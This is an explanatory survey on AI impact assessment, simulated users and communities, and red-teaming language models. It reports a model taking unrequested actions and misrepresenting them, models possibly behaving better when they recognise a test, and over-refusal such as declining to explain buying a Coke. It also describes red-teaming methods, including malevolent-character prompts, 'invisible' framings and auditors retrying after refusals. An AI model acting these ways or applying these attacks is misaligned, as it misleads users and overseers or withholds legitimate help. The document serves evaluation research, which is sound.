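| Media quality | Clickbait, errors, sensationalism | −0.34 |
| Education, security, social cohesion | Poor media literacy, hacking, polarisation | No statistically significant change |

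The largest change is among the least certain, since it comes from only three pairs of scenarios and 18 pairs of ratings. A more general problem is that the ratings depended on whether GPT-4 wrote a story in which the law worked. In one scenario, a reader named Mary feels trapped among partisan news stories. In the rewritten version, she notices the labels on AI-generated articles, seeks out human authors with opposing views and regains control. Raters naturally found this version less severe. But some lay writers in the earlier study expected readers to stop noticing labels. If GPT-4 had written that ending, the law would have looked much less useful.

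The ratings therefore show how people respond to GPT-4's account of the law, rather than what the law would do. The researchers accept that policy experts would need to check whether the described effects are plausible, and they suggest using the method to brainstorm before more expensive experiments or pilot schemes. The method would be more informative if the model wrote several endings for each scenario, including some in which people ignore or evade the law, and raters picked the one they found most believable. The same approach could help the app's designers compare a warning screen with a ban on official use.

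### Generated and retrieved scenarios compared

Language models tend to generate repetitive scenarios unless the prompt names specific impacts. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for ten scenarios about well-being without naming particular impacts, nine described mental harm and none physical harm. GPT-4 did much better with the detailed list derived from people's stories, but it failed to produce usable scenarios for 11 of the 50 impacts. One was discrimination, perhaps because its safety training discouraged the subject. A team relying on GPT-4 alone could have concluded that discrimination was not a risk.

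*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises a related concern that biases in a model's training data may also appear in the harms it suggests. A tool can at least discourage vague answers. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) tells the model that "creates bias in the system" is a bad answer, and that a good one would mention the system rating CVs with non-English names as lower quality. Specific suggestions like this are easier to test, though they aren't more likely to be true.

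Retrieved incidents are stronger evidence than generated scenarios because they show that a failure has already happened, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. RiskLens's collection had 346 incidents up to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next twenty months. AI may have caused more harm in the later period, but people may also have used it more, reported more of its failures or collected the reports more thoroughly. Farsight's warning symbol has a related weakness because it treats the number of similar reports as a rough sign of risk. It may flag a product in a field that journalists cover closely and miss a dangerous product that has no precedent.

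Some harms are unlikely to reach an incident database, such as an interpreter gradually losing hospital bookings to a free app. A generated scenario could describe that loss before anyone had documented it, but the team would then have to ask interpreters or hospitals whether it was realistic.

Researchers have also tried combining the two approaches by training models on reported harms. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* reports that small open models trained on news coverage of AI's negative impacts can produce coherent, relevant and plausible examples of such impacts. Such a model can suggest how past harms might recur in new products, though it may miss the kinds of harm that the news didn't cover.

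Wang and colleagues illustrate Farsight with an invented teacher, Rosa, who wants an AI tool to give feedback on students' essays. The articles Farsight retrieves are mostly about students using AI to cheat, which isn't her concern. Of the possible harms the language model generates, Rosa rates one, that students may miss feedback from someone who knows them, as very severe, and deletes another, that teachers will lose their jobs, as irrelevant. Farsight then displays an empty box with the words "increased labor?", and Rosa realises that checking the AI's comments might take longer than marking the essays herself.

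## Simulated users and simulated communities

A scenario about a nurse and a translation app can't show how the app will reply, so someone has to use it. Because human testers are slow and expensive, developers often use simulated users, which are programs that play the part of a person using the system. Researchers have also put hundreds of simulated users together in imitation online forums to see what a new community might be like.

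In Akrich's terms, a simulated user is the designer's imagined user, made able to reply. The system's replies to it are real evidence about the system, but the simulated user's behaviour is a guess about how people behave. Researchers have only recently begun to compare that guess with what people do.

### Building a simulated user

To test a chatbot that handles returns for an online shop, a developer might give a simulated user a goal, such as returning an air purifier that doesn't work well. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that developers can't steer a simulator towards a task without giving it a goal, but that if the instructions include every detail, the simulator just repeats them.

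The developer may give the simulated user a persona. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used personas with nine parts, including age, occupation, personality and spending habits. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tried short instructions about manner, such as telling the simulated user to be impatient and expect quick answers.

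The simulated user also has information that the chatbot can't see, such as a name, a postcode and a preference for a refund through PayPal. The chatbot has to ask for these details or the user has to mention them, and without them the conversation would have little to cover.

Finally, the simulation needs a stopping rule. Suh and colleagues ended a conversation when the simulator produced an end marker or after five exchanges, which was long enough for 91% of the real conversations they used. Wang and colleagues asked the simulator after every reply whether to stop.

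During the test, a program sends the simulator its instructions and the conversation so far, and the simulator writes the customer's next message. The chatbot replies, and the cycle repeats. Because a model's output is partly random, developers may run each task several times.

Researchers can score the result in several ways. A program can check whether the shop's database ends up in the correct state, with the right item marked for return. A grader can read the conversation and give it a mark. The grader may also see the customer's goal, which was hidden from the chatbot, to help judge whether the chatbot worked out what the customer wanted. The simulated user can also fill in a satisfaction survey.

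### From rules to language models

Simulated users are older than large language models. Early ones followed written rules, as Naous and colleagues recount. Each had a goal and an agenda, a list of pending actions that determined what it would say next.

Search engineers built simulated searchers for similar reasons. A simple one moves down a page of results, clicks each result with a probability that depends on its position and relevance, and stops when it has found enough or gives up. An engineer can run thousands of these searchers on two rankings to estimate which one leads people to a useful page sooner, without showing real users the worse one.

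Newer simulated searchers use language models, which can also write the queries. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists three such projects. One used 296 search sessions by 31 people to test whether the program could predict what searchers clicked and when they stopped. These measures suit a page of links, but people have much less to click when a search engine writes its own answer. A simulator would then have to predict whether the searcher believes the answer, which can't be measured from clicks.

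The usual way to simulate a user in conversation is to tell an assistant model to play one. This works less well than expected because the model keeps behaving like an assistant. In one of Naous and colleagues' tests, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. It also hardly ever ended a conversation at the right point.

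Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8B, on the user's side of real conversations. They took about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. The model learned to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker after the last reply. They started with a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant, because this predicted real users' words better than starting with an assistant model.

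UserLM-8B stayed in the user's role in 94% of cases. An AI-text detector rated its messages 80% likely, on average, to be written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

The choice of simulator greatly affected the test results. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, which may be right, but no people did the same tasks for comparison. UserLM-8B also added demands, such as forbidding certain built-in functions, which could have made the tasks harder than those real users would have set.

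### A test with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues had people do the same tasks as the simulated users. They borrowed the term "Sim2Real gap" from robotics, where a robot that performs well in simulation may fail in the real world. They use it to mean the difference between how simulated users and real people behave or judge.

The study used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests for an airline and a shop. In each of its 165 tasks, a customer has a goal, and an AI agent has a database, company rules and software tools for changing orders or bookings. Normally a language model plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the role, with three people doing each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same agent, GPT-5.2.

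They compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions: communication style, the way customers gave information, the way they sought or expressed clarity, and their reaction to errors. Each dimension combines several measurements, such as the share of messages containing a polite phrase. For each measurement, a Dice score compares the simulator's value *M* with the human value *H*:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

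The score is 100 if the values are equal. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 47.6. The score for a dimension, *D*, is the average of its Dice scores.

The User-Sim Index (USI) adds two further comparisons. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its rate with people, averaged over tasks of five levels of difficulty. Mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far the simulator's ratings of the agent differ from people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the average of all six parts:

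USI = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)) / 6

The table gives these parts for three simulators. The column for people shows how closely different groups of participants resembled one another.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
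| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. Its largest shortfall was in communication style, where every simulator did badly. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

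In the conversation about the air purifier, for example, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the human customer typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it had forgotten the order number. The person needed eight messages, compared with three for GPT-4o. In an airline task, the agent called up the wrong booking, and the human customer bluntly repeated that it was wrong. When GPT-4o learned that a booking was not for the trip it wanted to change, it apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

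Such customers make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 requests but could get about 36.

The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators specially trained to imitate people, including UserLM-8B, than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the simulators followed complex instructions poorly, not because they were more realistic. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator that makes a test harder therefore does not necessarily make it more realistic.

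Simulators were also poor judges of the agent. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. But people's judgments also differed from the automatic database check. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Some participants may have missed a mistake in their booking, but later audits also found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. A developer would learn more by reporting both the participants' judgments and the check's results than by choosing one.

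### More capable models and better instructions

More capable models did not reliably make better simulated users. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. OpenAI's models were an exception, improving from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Zhou and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so later models may not fit this pattern.

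Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5-mini's habits as a simulated user by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and it showed less emotion than before. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The result suggests that correcting one habit can worsen another, though one small experiment doesn't rule out a better prompt.

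The human results aren't a perfect standard either. The participants were playing customers and had no money or holiday at stake. The researchers also had a model screen out conversations where participants played the part badly or answered the survey carelessly. When they checked the screening on 51 conversations, it had rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the screening tended to remove awkward people, simulators may be even further from real customers than the index suggests.

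Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents' ranking changes, the developer knows not to rely on the simulated result.

### Planning and writing

Wang and colleagues found similar differences outside customer service. They compared human and simulated users in conversations about planning trips, meals and gifts, and about learning a new skill. The human participants came from a range of professional backgrounds, and the simulated users had 85 different personas.

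| | 146 people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,124 | 1,856 |
| Average number of exchanges | 4.44 | 3.82 |
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 37 | 178 |
| Polite conversations | 4.71% | 99.84% |
| Only positive feedback | 25.05% | 99.62% |
| User promised to follow the advice | 13.61% | 95.58% |

The comparison wasn't perfectly even. People talked to assistants from several companies and had a wider range of tasks, while simulated users talked only to GPT models. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 95 percentage points in politeness.

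Participants also reported more invented facts in their own conversations than other people found when checking the simulated ones. Participants asked for specific things such as weather forecasts and web links, which often led the assistants to make something up. The size of the difference is uncertain because different people checked the two sets of conversations. Still, a simulated traveller who thanks the assistant for a general plan may never ask for the details that would expose a fault.

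Both groups usually began with an overall plan and then refined parts of it, so simulated users may be realistic enough for some purposes. Suh and colleagues measured how useful they are for one of these, training a better assistant.

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user each one practised with. One simulated user was a model instructed to play a user. Another, like UserLM-8B, was trained on real messages from WildChat. The assistants earned rewards when other models judged that they had served the user's goal well.

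The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each step. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which was no clear improvement. The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing model.

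Personas made the role-playing simulator more useful on a separate set of real users' requests, but still less useful than the learned simulator. Using a larger model for role-playing gave no clear improvement, while larger learned simulators produced better assistants.

The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that same simulator, but only 72.9 with the learned one. The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the learned one. A developer who uses the same simulator for training and for testing before release could easily mistake an assistant's familiarity with that simulator for skill with people.

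The difference in tasks may explain why UserLM-8B scored low on the User-Sim Index despite these results. Writing help is close to the ordinary chats from which such models learn, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and bookings. Suh and colleagues also found no clear advantage for the learned simulator in mathematics and programming. A simulator that helped to train a good writing assistant therefore won't necessarily simulate customers at a shop's returns desk well.

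### Simulated communities

Some problems appear only when many people use a system together. A few friends testing a new forum are unlikely to insult one another, so its designer may not learn about trolls until they have driven members away.

*Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) proposed filling a forum with simulated members before it launches. Its tool, SimReddit, imitates a subreddit, one of the many forums on Reddit. The designer describes the forum's purpose, sets its rules and writes about ten personas. GPT-3 expands these into 1,000 personas and writes posts as some of them.

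After each post, the program adds a reply with a probability of around 65%. It repeats this until no reply is added or the thread has about eight replies. Half of the replies come from a new persona, and the others from someone already in the conversation. The designer can also insert a troll or a moderator to see how a thread might continue, or regenerate the conversation to see other outcomes.

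To test whether the posts were believable, Park and colleagues recreated 50 subreddits that had opened after GPT-3's release, so the model couldn't have memorised them. They showed 200 online participants pairs of conversations and asked which one was real. Each participant saw one of four kinds of imitation. Participants chose wrongly 41% of the time when the imitation came from the full version of SimReddit, and 32% of the time when paid people wrote it. Guessing would give 50%. Without the forum's description, SimReddit's rate fell to 21%, so much of its realism came from information about the forum's subject.

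Sixteen designers then used SimReddit to plan their own forums, and 15 of them revised their plans. One, who was designing a forum about international affairs, saw a post about Russian troops and realised that moderators would need to watch for organised propaganda. Another tested a warning to a troll, got three possible replies (an apology, a protest and an insult to the whole community), and decided on a different response to each.

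The designers didn't treat the posts as predictions, and Park and colleagues advise against doing so. Results about rules need particular caution because the program's instructions to GPT-3 describe each persona as someone whose comments obey the forum's rules. If insults become rarer after a designer bans trolling, that is partly because the program has instructed GPT-3 to portray members who don't troll. GPT-4's stories about the AI Act had much the same weakness. SimReddit is therefore more useful for discovering that a forum needs a rule than for testing whether the rule will work.

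### Comparisons with real groups

Most checks on simulated users involve one user and one assistant, as *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) points out. Since 2025, researchers have done more to check simulated groups.

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the believability test with newer models and real Reddit conversations. The 203 participants mistook the simulated conversation for the real one 39% of the time. They were better at spotting simulations by GPT-4o than by Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The participants who spotted simulations best often mentioned tone and formality, and some noticed excessive politeness or a lack of swearing.

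Even if every thread in a simulated forum could fool a reader, the forum as a whole could still have far too few arguments. *ThreadBench* (2026) offers one way to check for this, comparing simulated discussions with 9,817 real Reddit threads on 12 measures. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested imitations of X users in English and German. They argue that researchers should check a simulation's realism in the setting it was built for.

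*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) did this for a technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit. The researchers ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared them with 30 real 30-day periods. The numbers of users and new posts were similar, but this is weak evidence of realism because the researchers had used real data from the forum to set its size and activity. The simulated forum had more comments and longer threads than the real one.

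The simulation also made opening posts much more toxic than real ones, and comments less toxic. A moderator who planned from it might watch new posts closely and miss abuse in the comments.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared groups of people simulated by 12 open-weight models with the results of well-known human experiments. In one experiment, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. People typically begin by giving about half and then give less. Eight of the 11 models with usable results matched people's contributions in the first round, but none matched them at the end.

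The results could also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Swapping the order of two choices in the instructions reduced one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated societies currently support "exploratory claims and no more". *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a mismatch between how well such simulations reproduce group behaviour and how well they reproduce individuals, so even a correct group total can be misleading.

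An exploratory claim can still be useful to a forum's designer. The designer who saw the post about Russian troops needed only to learn that propaganda was possible. The simulation would have been little help in deciding how many moderators to hire, because that depends on how the community develops over weeks or months.

### Hostile, confused and persistent users

A simulated user who is too polite gives a poor idea of how a system will treat difficult people. A chatbot that stays calm with a courteous customer may respond differently to someone who insults it for an hour, misunderstands every answer or makes the same request twenty times.

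Developers can make simulated users less cooperative. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes one that asks for unavailable services, goes off topic, becomes impatient and sends incomplete messages. Leading AI agents did significantly worse with it, and sometimes made up more information. This kind of simulator is useful for testing how agents handle ordinary frustration and confusion, but a customer can do all four things without meaning harm.

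Zhou and colleagues' results are even less informative about abuse. Their participants had ordinary requests, and nobody was told to steal from the shop or trick the airline's agent into revealing another passenger's details. A perfect User-Sim Index would therefore have shown only that a simulator resembled these customers. The index also compares averages, which would hardly change if one customer in 500 made thirty false refund claims in different words. A simulator could score very well without ever behaving like that customer.

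The fraudsters in the translation-app scenario are dangerous because they open new accounts when they reach a limit, share what works and have a reason to continue. A simulator needs information about those tactics, and ordinary chats may contain few examples. Making the simulator ruder wouldn't solve this, since the fraudsters might be polite.

Simulated communities have a similar gap. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) observes that most studies focus on typical members and the group's overall behaviour, although a few extreme members may have a large influence. SimReddit can include trolls, but a persona described only as "a troll" produces obvious insults more readily than patient manipulation. Tomašević and colleagues chose a model without the usual safety restrictions because these tend to make simulated people polite and agreeable. Their forum became hostile, but its misplaced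 toxicity shows that removing the restrictions doesn't make the hostility realistic.

A convincing simulated community could itself be misused. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that someone could post simulated conversations on a real site to create a false impression of agreement. Park and colleagues recommend giving access only to vetted designers and keeping records of what the tool produces.

Failures in a simulation usually deserve more attention than successes. If a translation app reads the "once" in "once a day" as the Spanish word for eleven when a simulated nurse uses it patiently, it will probably do the same for a real nurse in a hurry. But if a shop's chatbot refuses a simulated customer's false refund claim, the shop has learned only that this one attempt failed. To find out what a determined fraudster could do, the shop needs people, or models playing attackers, to keep trying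 until something works.

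## Red-teaming by people and by models

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. By the 1960s the US military used the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security specialists borrowed the idea. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background had heard of red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

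Suppose a company is about to release a writing assistant that drafts product descriptions, newsletters and customer replies for small businesses. Someone on the team worries that people will use it to mass-produce fake reviews.

### A human exercise, from the worry to the retest

The team first has to describe the harm precisely enough to test for it. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, reject general aims such as "the assistant should be trustworthy", because nobody can say when a system has violated one. A testable objective would be that the assistant must not write batches of reviews from invented customers. Misuse cases are a good source of such objectives. The team should also record why it chose this harm over others and how much risk it will accept. Feffer and colleagues include both items in a planning checklist.

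Then the team recruits testers. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of red team: handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and language models. Crowd members usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pursue the harms that were easiest to produce. Experts had longer, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. To test for fake reviews, the company might hire a former moderator from a shopping site and a freelance marketer. A restaurant owner who has suffered from invented complaints would also be useful, since the marketer may think only of invented praise.

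Each tester gets a role and a goal. One plays the owner of a marketing agency who has promised a client a hundred five-star reviews by Friday, and another plays a hotel owner who wants to damage a rival. A very specific brief limits testers to what the company has already imagined, while a very loose one lets them spend time on problems that have little to do with real use.

Testers record every attempt, including those that fail. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list what a complete test case should specify, and the table applies their list to an invented attempt.

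| Part of the test case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor's abilities | The owner of a small agency, with an ordinary paid account and no technical skill |
| Starting state | The version planned for release, with its filters on and a new account |
| Input | A request for forty reviews of a kettle, each in a different customer's voice |
| Expected effect | The assistant writes all forty |
| Observed behaviour | It writes them in four trials out of ten and declines in six |
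| Objective violated | No batches of reviews by customers who don't exist |

The ten trials allow for the randomness in a model's replies. If the record contained only "the assistant wrote fake reviews", the engineers could not reproduce the fault or tell later whether they had fixed it.

Someone other than the tester should then label the outcomes, using a definition written beforehand. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as a single fake review, or forty that the assistant has marked as samples. It should also separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. If an honest café owner asks for a newsletter and the assistant invents a quotation from a delighted customer, the result is a fake testimonial, but no attacker caused it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call this a model failure and leave it to quality control, though the company still needs to fix it.

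The fix might be further training, a filter, or a limit on how many reviews an account can draft in a day. Testers then repeat the original attempts and try new ones designed to get around the fix, as a real agency would. They should also try honest requests that look similar, such as a traveller dictating a hotel review in a second language or a teacher preparing a lesson on spotting fakes. Safety measures can easily block harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which a model refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

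If the testers find nothing, the company has learned only that these scenarios failed with the kind of attacker it had in mind.

### Two experiments from 2022

Large-scale red-teaming of language models began with two projects in 2022, one using people and the other using a model.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Each worker wrote a short plan, then talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave workers two chances per turn to find a fault, and their choices produced examples for training safer models. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful.

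The assistant ran on models of three sizes, each tested with no special safety measure and with each of three different ones. When a scoring program judged the replies, larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones if they had been trained on human feedback, but the other models showed no such trend. The workers' ratings showed no clear effect of size for any type of model.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their data. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, and some reused a fill-in-the-blank insult to finish more paid tasks. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models were trained on code. The company's staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the dataset doesn't include this attack. Some workers asked for bomb-making instructions, and it was unclear whether they knew enough to judge the answers.

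People also disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 attempts on the five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used a language model instead of crowdworkers. The model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. The method also found problems that few people would have thought to look for, such as the chatbot sometimes giving out a real hospital's telephone number as its own.

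Perez and colleagues then trained the questioner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. Thousands of such successes may reveal only one fault in the chatbot. The researchers penalised the questioner for straying too far from its earlier style, and a stronger penalty gave more varied questions but fewer offensive replies.

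People and models also attacked differently. In a comparison set written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2% to 19% of the model's questions, depending on how the researchers produced them. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using both people and models.

Newer tools automate much more of red-teaming. A capable model can now follow a written brief, keep up a long conversation and change tactics when the target system refuses, without special training for each target. Another model can judge the conversation against a written standard.

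### Petri and Bloom

Petri, the best documented of these tools, came out in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic released a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in evaluation (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

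An audit begins with a seed, a paragraph describing a situation to explore. A seed for the writing assistant might describe a marketing agency that has promised a client some reviews, and specify that the user should begin with ordinary requests. A model called the auditor invents the agency and its owner, writes the assistant's background instructions and plays the customer. It also makes up the results of any software tools the assistant tries to use. The system under test, called the target, replies as it would to a customer. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

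In Petri, a judge model scores each conversation, which by default lasts at most 30 turns. The tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in scales, including flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. For each scale, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and a written reason that cites particular messages, so a person can check the score. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can write their own.

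Writing a good seed takes several attempts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends trying drafts on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, and reading the resulting conversations. If a seed is vague, the auditor tends to fill the gaps with implausible details, so the researchers added specific names, places and background. They also made temptations subtler, but some targets then overlooked them, so a low score does not always mean that the model resisted temptation.

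The results published with Petri 2.0 in January 2026 are based on 181 seeds. Each of two auditors ran every seed once, and three judges scored every conversation, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, then among the newest models, did best. They rarely helped with misuse, while earlier generations much more often gave replies that could help someone make harmful drugs or plan a terrorist attack. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked about them.

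Two of the three judge models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose models did best. This calls for caution, because models can favour others from the same company. In a test with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, Claude models sometimes chose an option because it was tied to them.

Bloom measures how often one behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. Models analyse a description of the behaviour, invent scenarios that might bring it out, and act them out with the target, then a judge scores the results. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates seeds and a scoring guide and then uses them in Petri. The company could use Petri to explore how its assistant responds to a dishonest agency.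 If it found fake reviews, it could use Bloom to generate a hundred scenarios about them and compare the old and new versions of the assistant.

### How far to trust the judge and the auditor

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean an identical order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a correlation of 0.75. The models and the researchers agreed best on very high and very low scores, which matter most for a pass-or-fail threshold. But the sample was small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying these two models' mistakes.

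They also gave models ten odd habits through hidden instructions, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects, to see whether Bloom could distinguish the altered models from unaltered ones. It succeeded for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model did just as much. The result is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers used the same description to create each habit and to specify what Bloom should look for. A company rarely has such an exact description of a fault in its own product.

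Scores also depend on the model that plays the user. One planted habit was to become steadily peppier during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the scores of the altered and unaltered models differed by about one point out of ten. When other models played the user, they differed by about six. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model barely had the habit.

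Audits can also look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge pairs of conversations, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The judge mistook the audit for real use only 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. These audits covered programming tasks. The researchers had no such success with ordinary chats, which are closer to what a writing assistant does. Dish, an add-on to the third version of Petri, runs audits with the target's real instructions and surrounding software.

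Bloom's judge is also less suited to questions of fact. It can recognise flattery but may misjudge whether a complicated calculation is right. Whether a review is fake is also partly a question of fact. An invented hotel stay can read exactly like a real one, so the judge has to rely on what the user has revealed.

### Changing the persona

In persona-based red-teaming, the tester or the auditor model plays a character. The agency owner and the jealous hotelier are personas, and an assistant might refuse one and help the other. A persona doesn't have to be hostile. When Bloom tested an unaltered Claude model for inappropriate emotional bonding, it reported worrying levels in 40% of conversations, especially when the user seemed isolated and vulnerable. A test that used only cheerful, busy people might have missed most of this. But the lonely users also said different things than the others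 did, so the figure doesn't show how much of the problem came from the persona.

To find out whether a user's stated identity affects the assistant's response, a tester has to change the persona and keep the request the same. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom can't normally guarantee this because the model playing the user improvises, although Bloom has a fixed mode for single exchanges. A team testing a writing assistant could send the same request for reviews many times each as an agency owner, as a teacher and as someone who gives no reason. If the teacher succeeded far more often, the team would know that the assistant relies on a claim it can't check.

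Another approach is to vary the real people who make the attacks. Google researchers did this in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). They expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group best and therefore to make more realistic attackers. So they aimed to have members of the targeted group make half of the attacks on it and outsiders make the rest. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in their success at getting the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes. Identity made more difference when people judged the model's replies.

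### Whose harms testers notice

Testers tend to look for problems they already know, and red teams have rarely been representative of the public. Of the 115 workers who answered Ganguli and colleagues' survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic, and none was under 25. Because the data were anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether workers' backgrounds had affected their attacks.

STAR tries to correct this with structured sampling. A program gave each of 225 testers a random combination of up to five instructions: which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. In January 2024 the testers produced 8,360 conversations, spread fairly evenly over the groups. Members of the targeted group judged most of the attacks on that group. Weidinger and colleagues also had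 some outsiders judge them, to test whether group membership affected the judgments.

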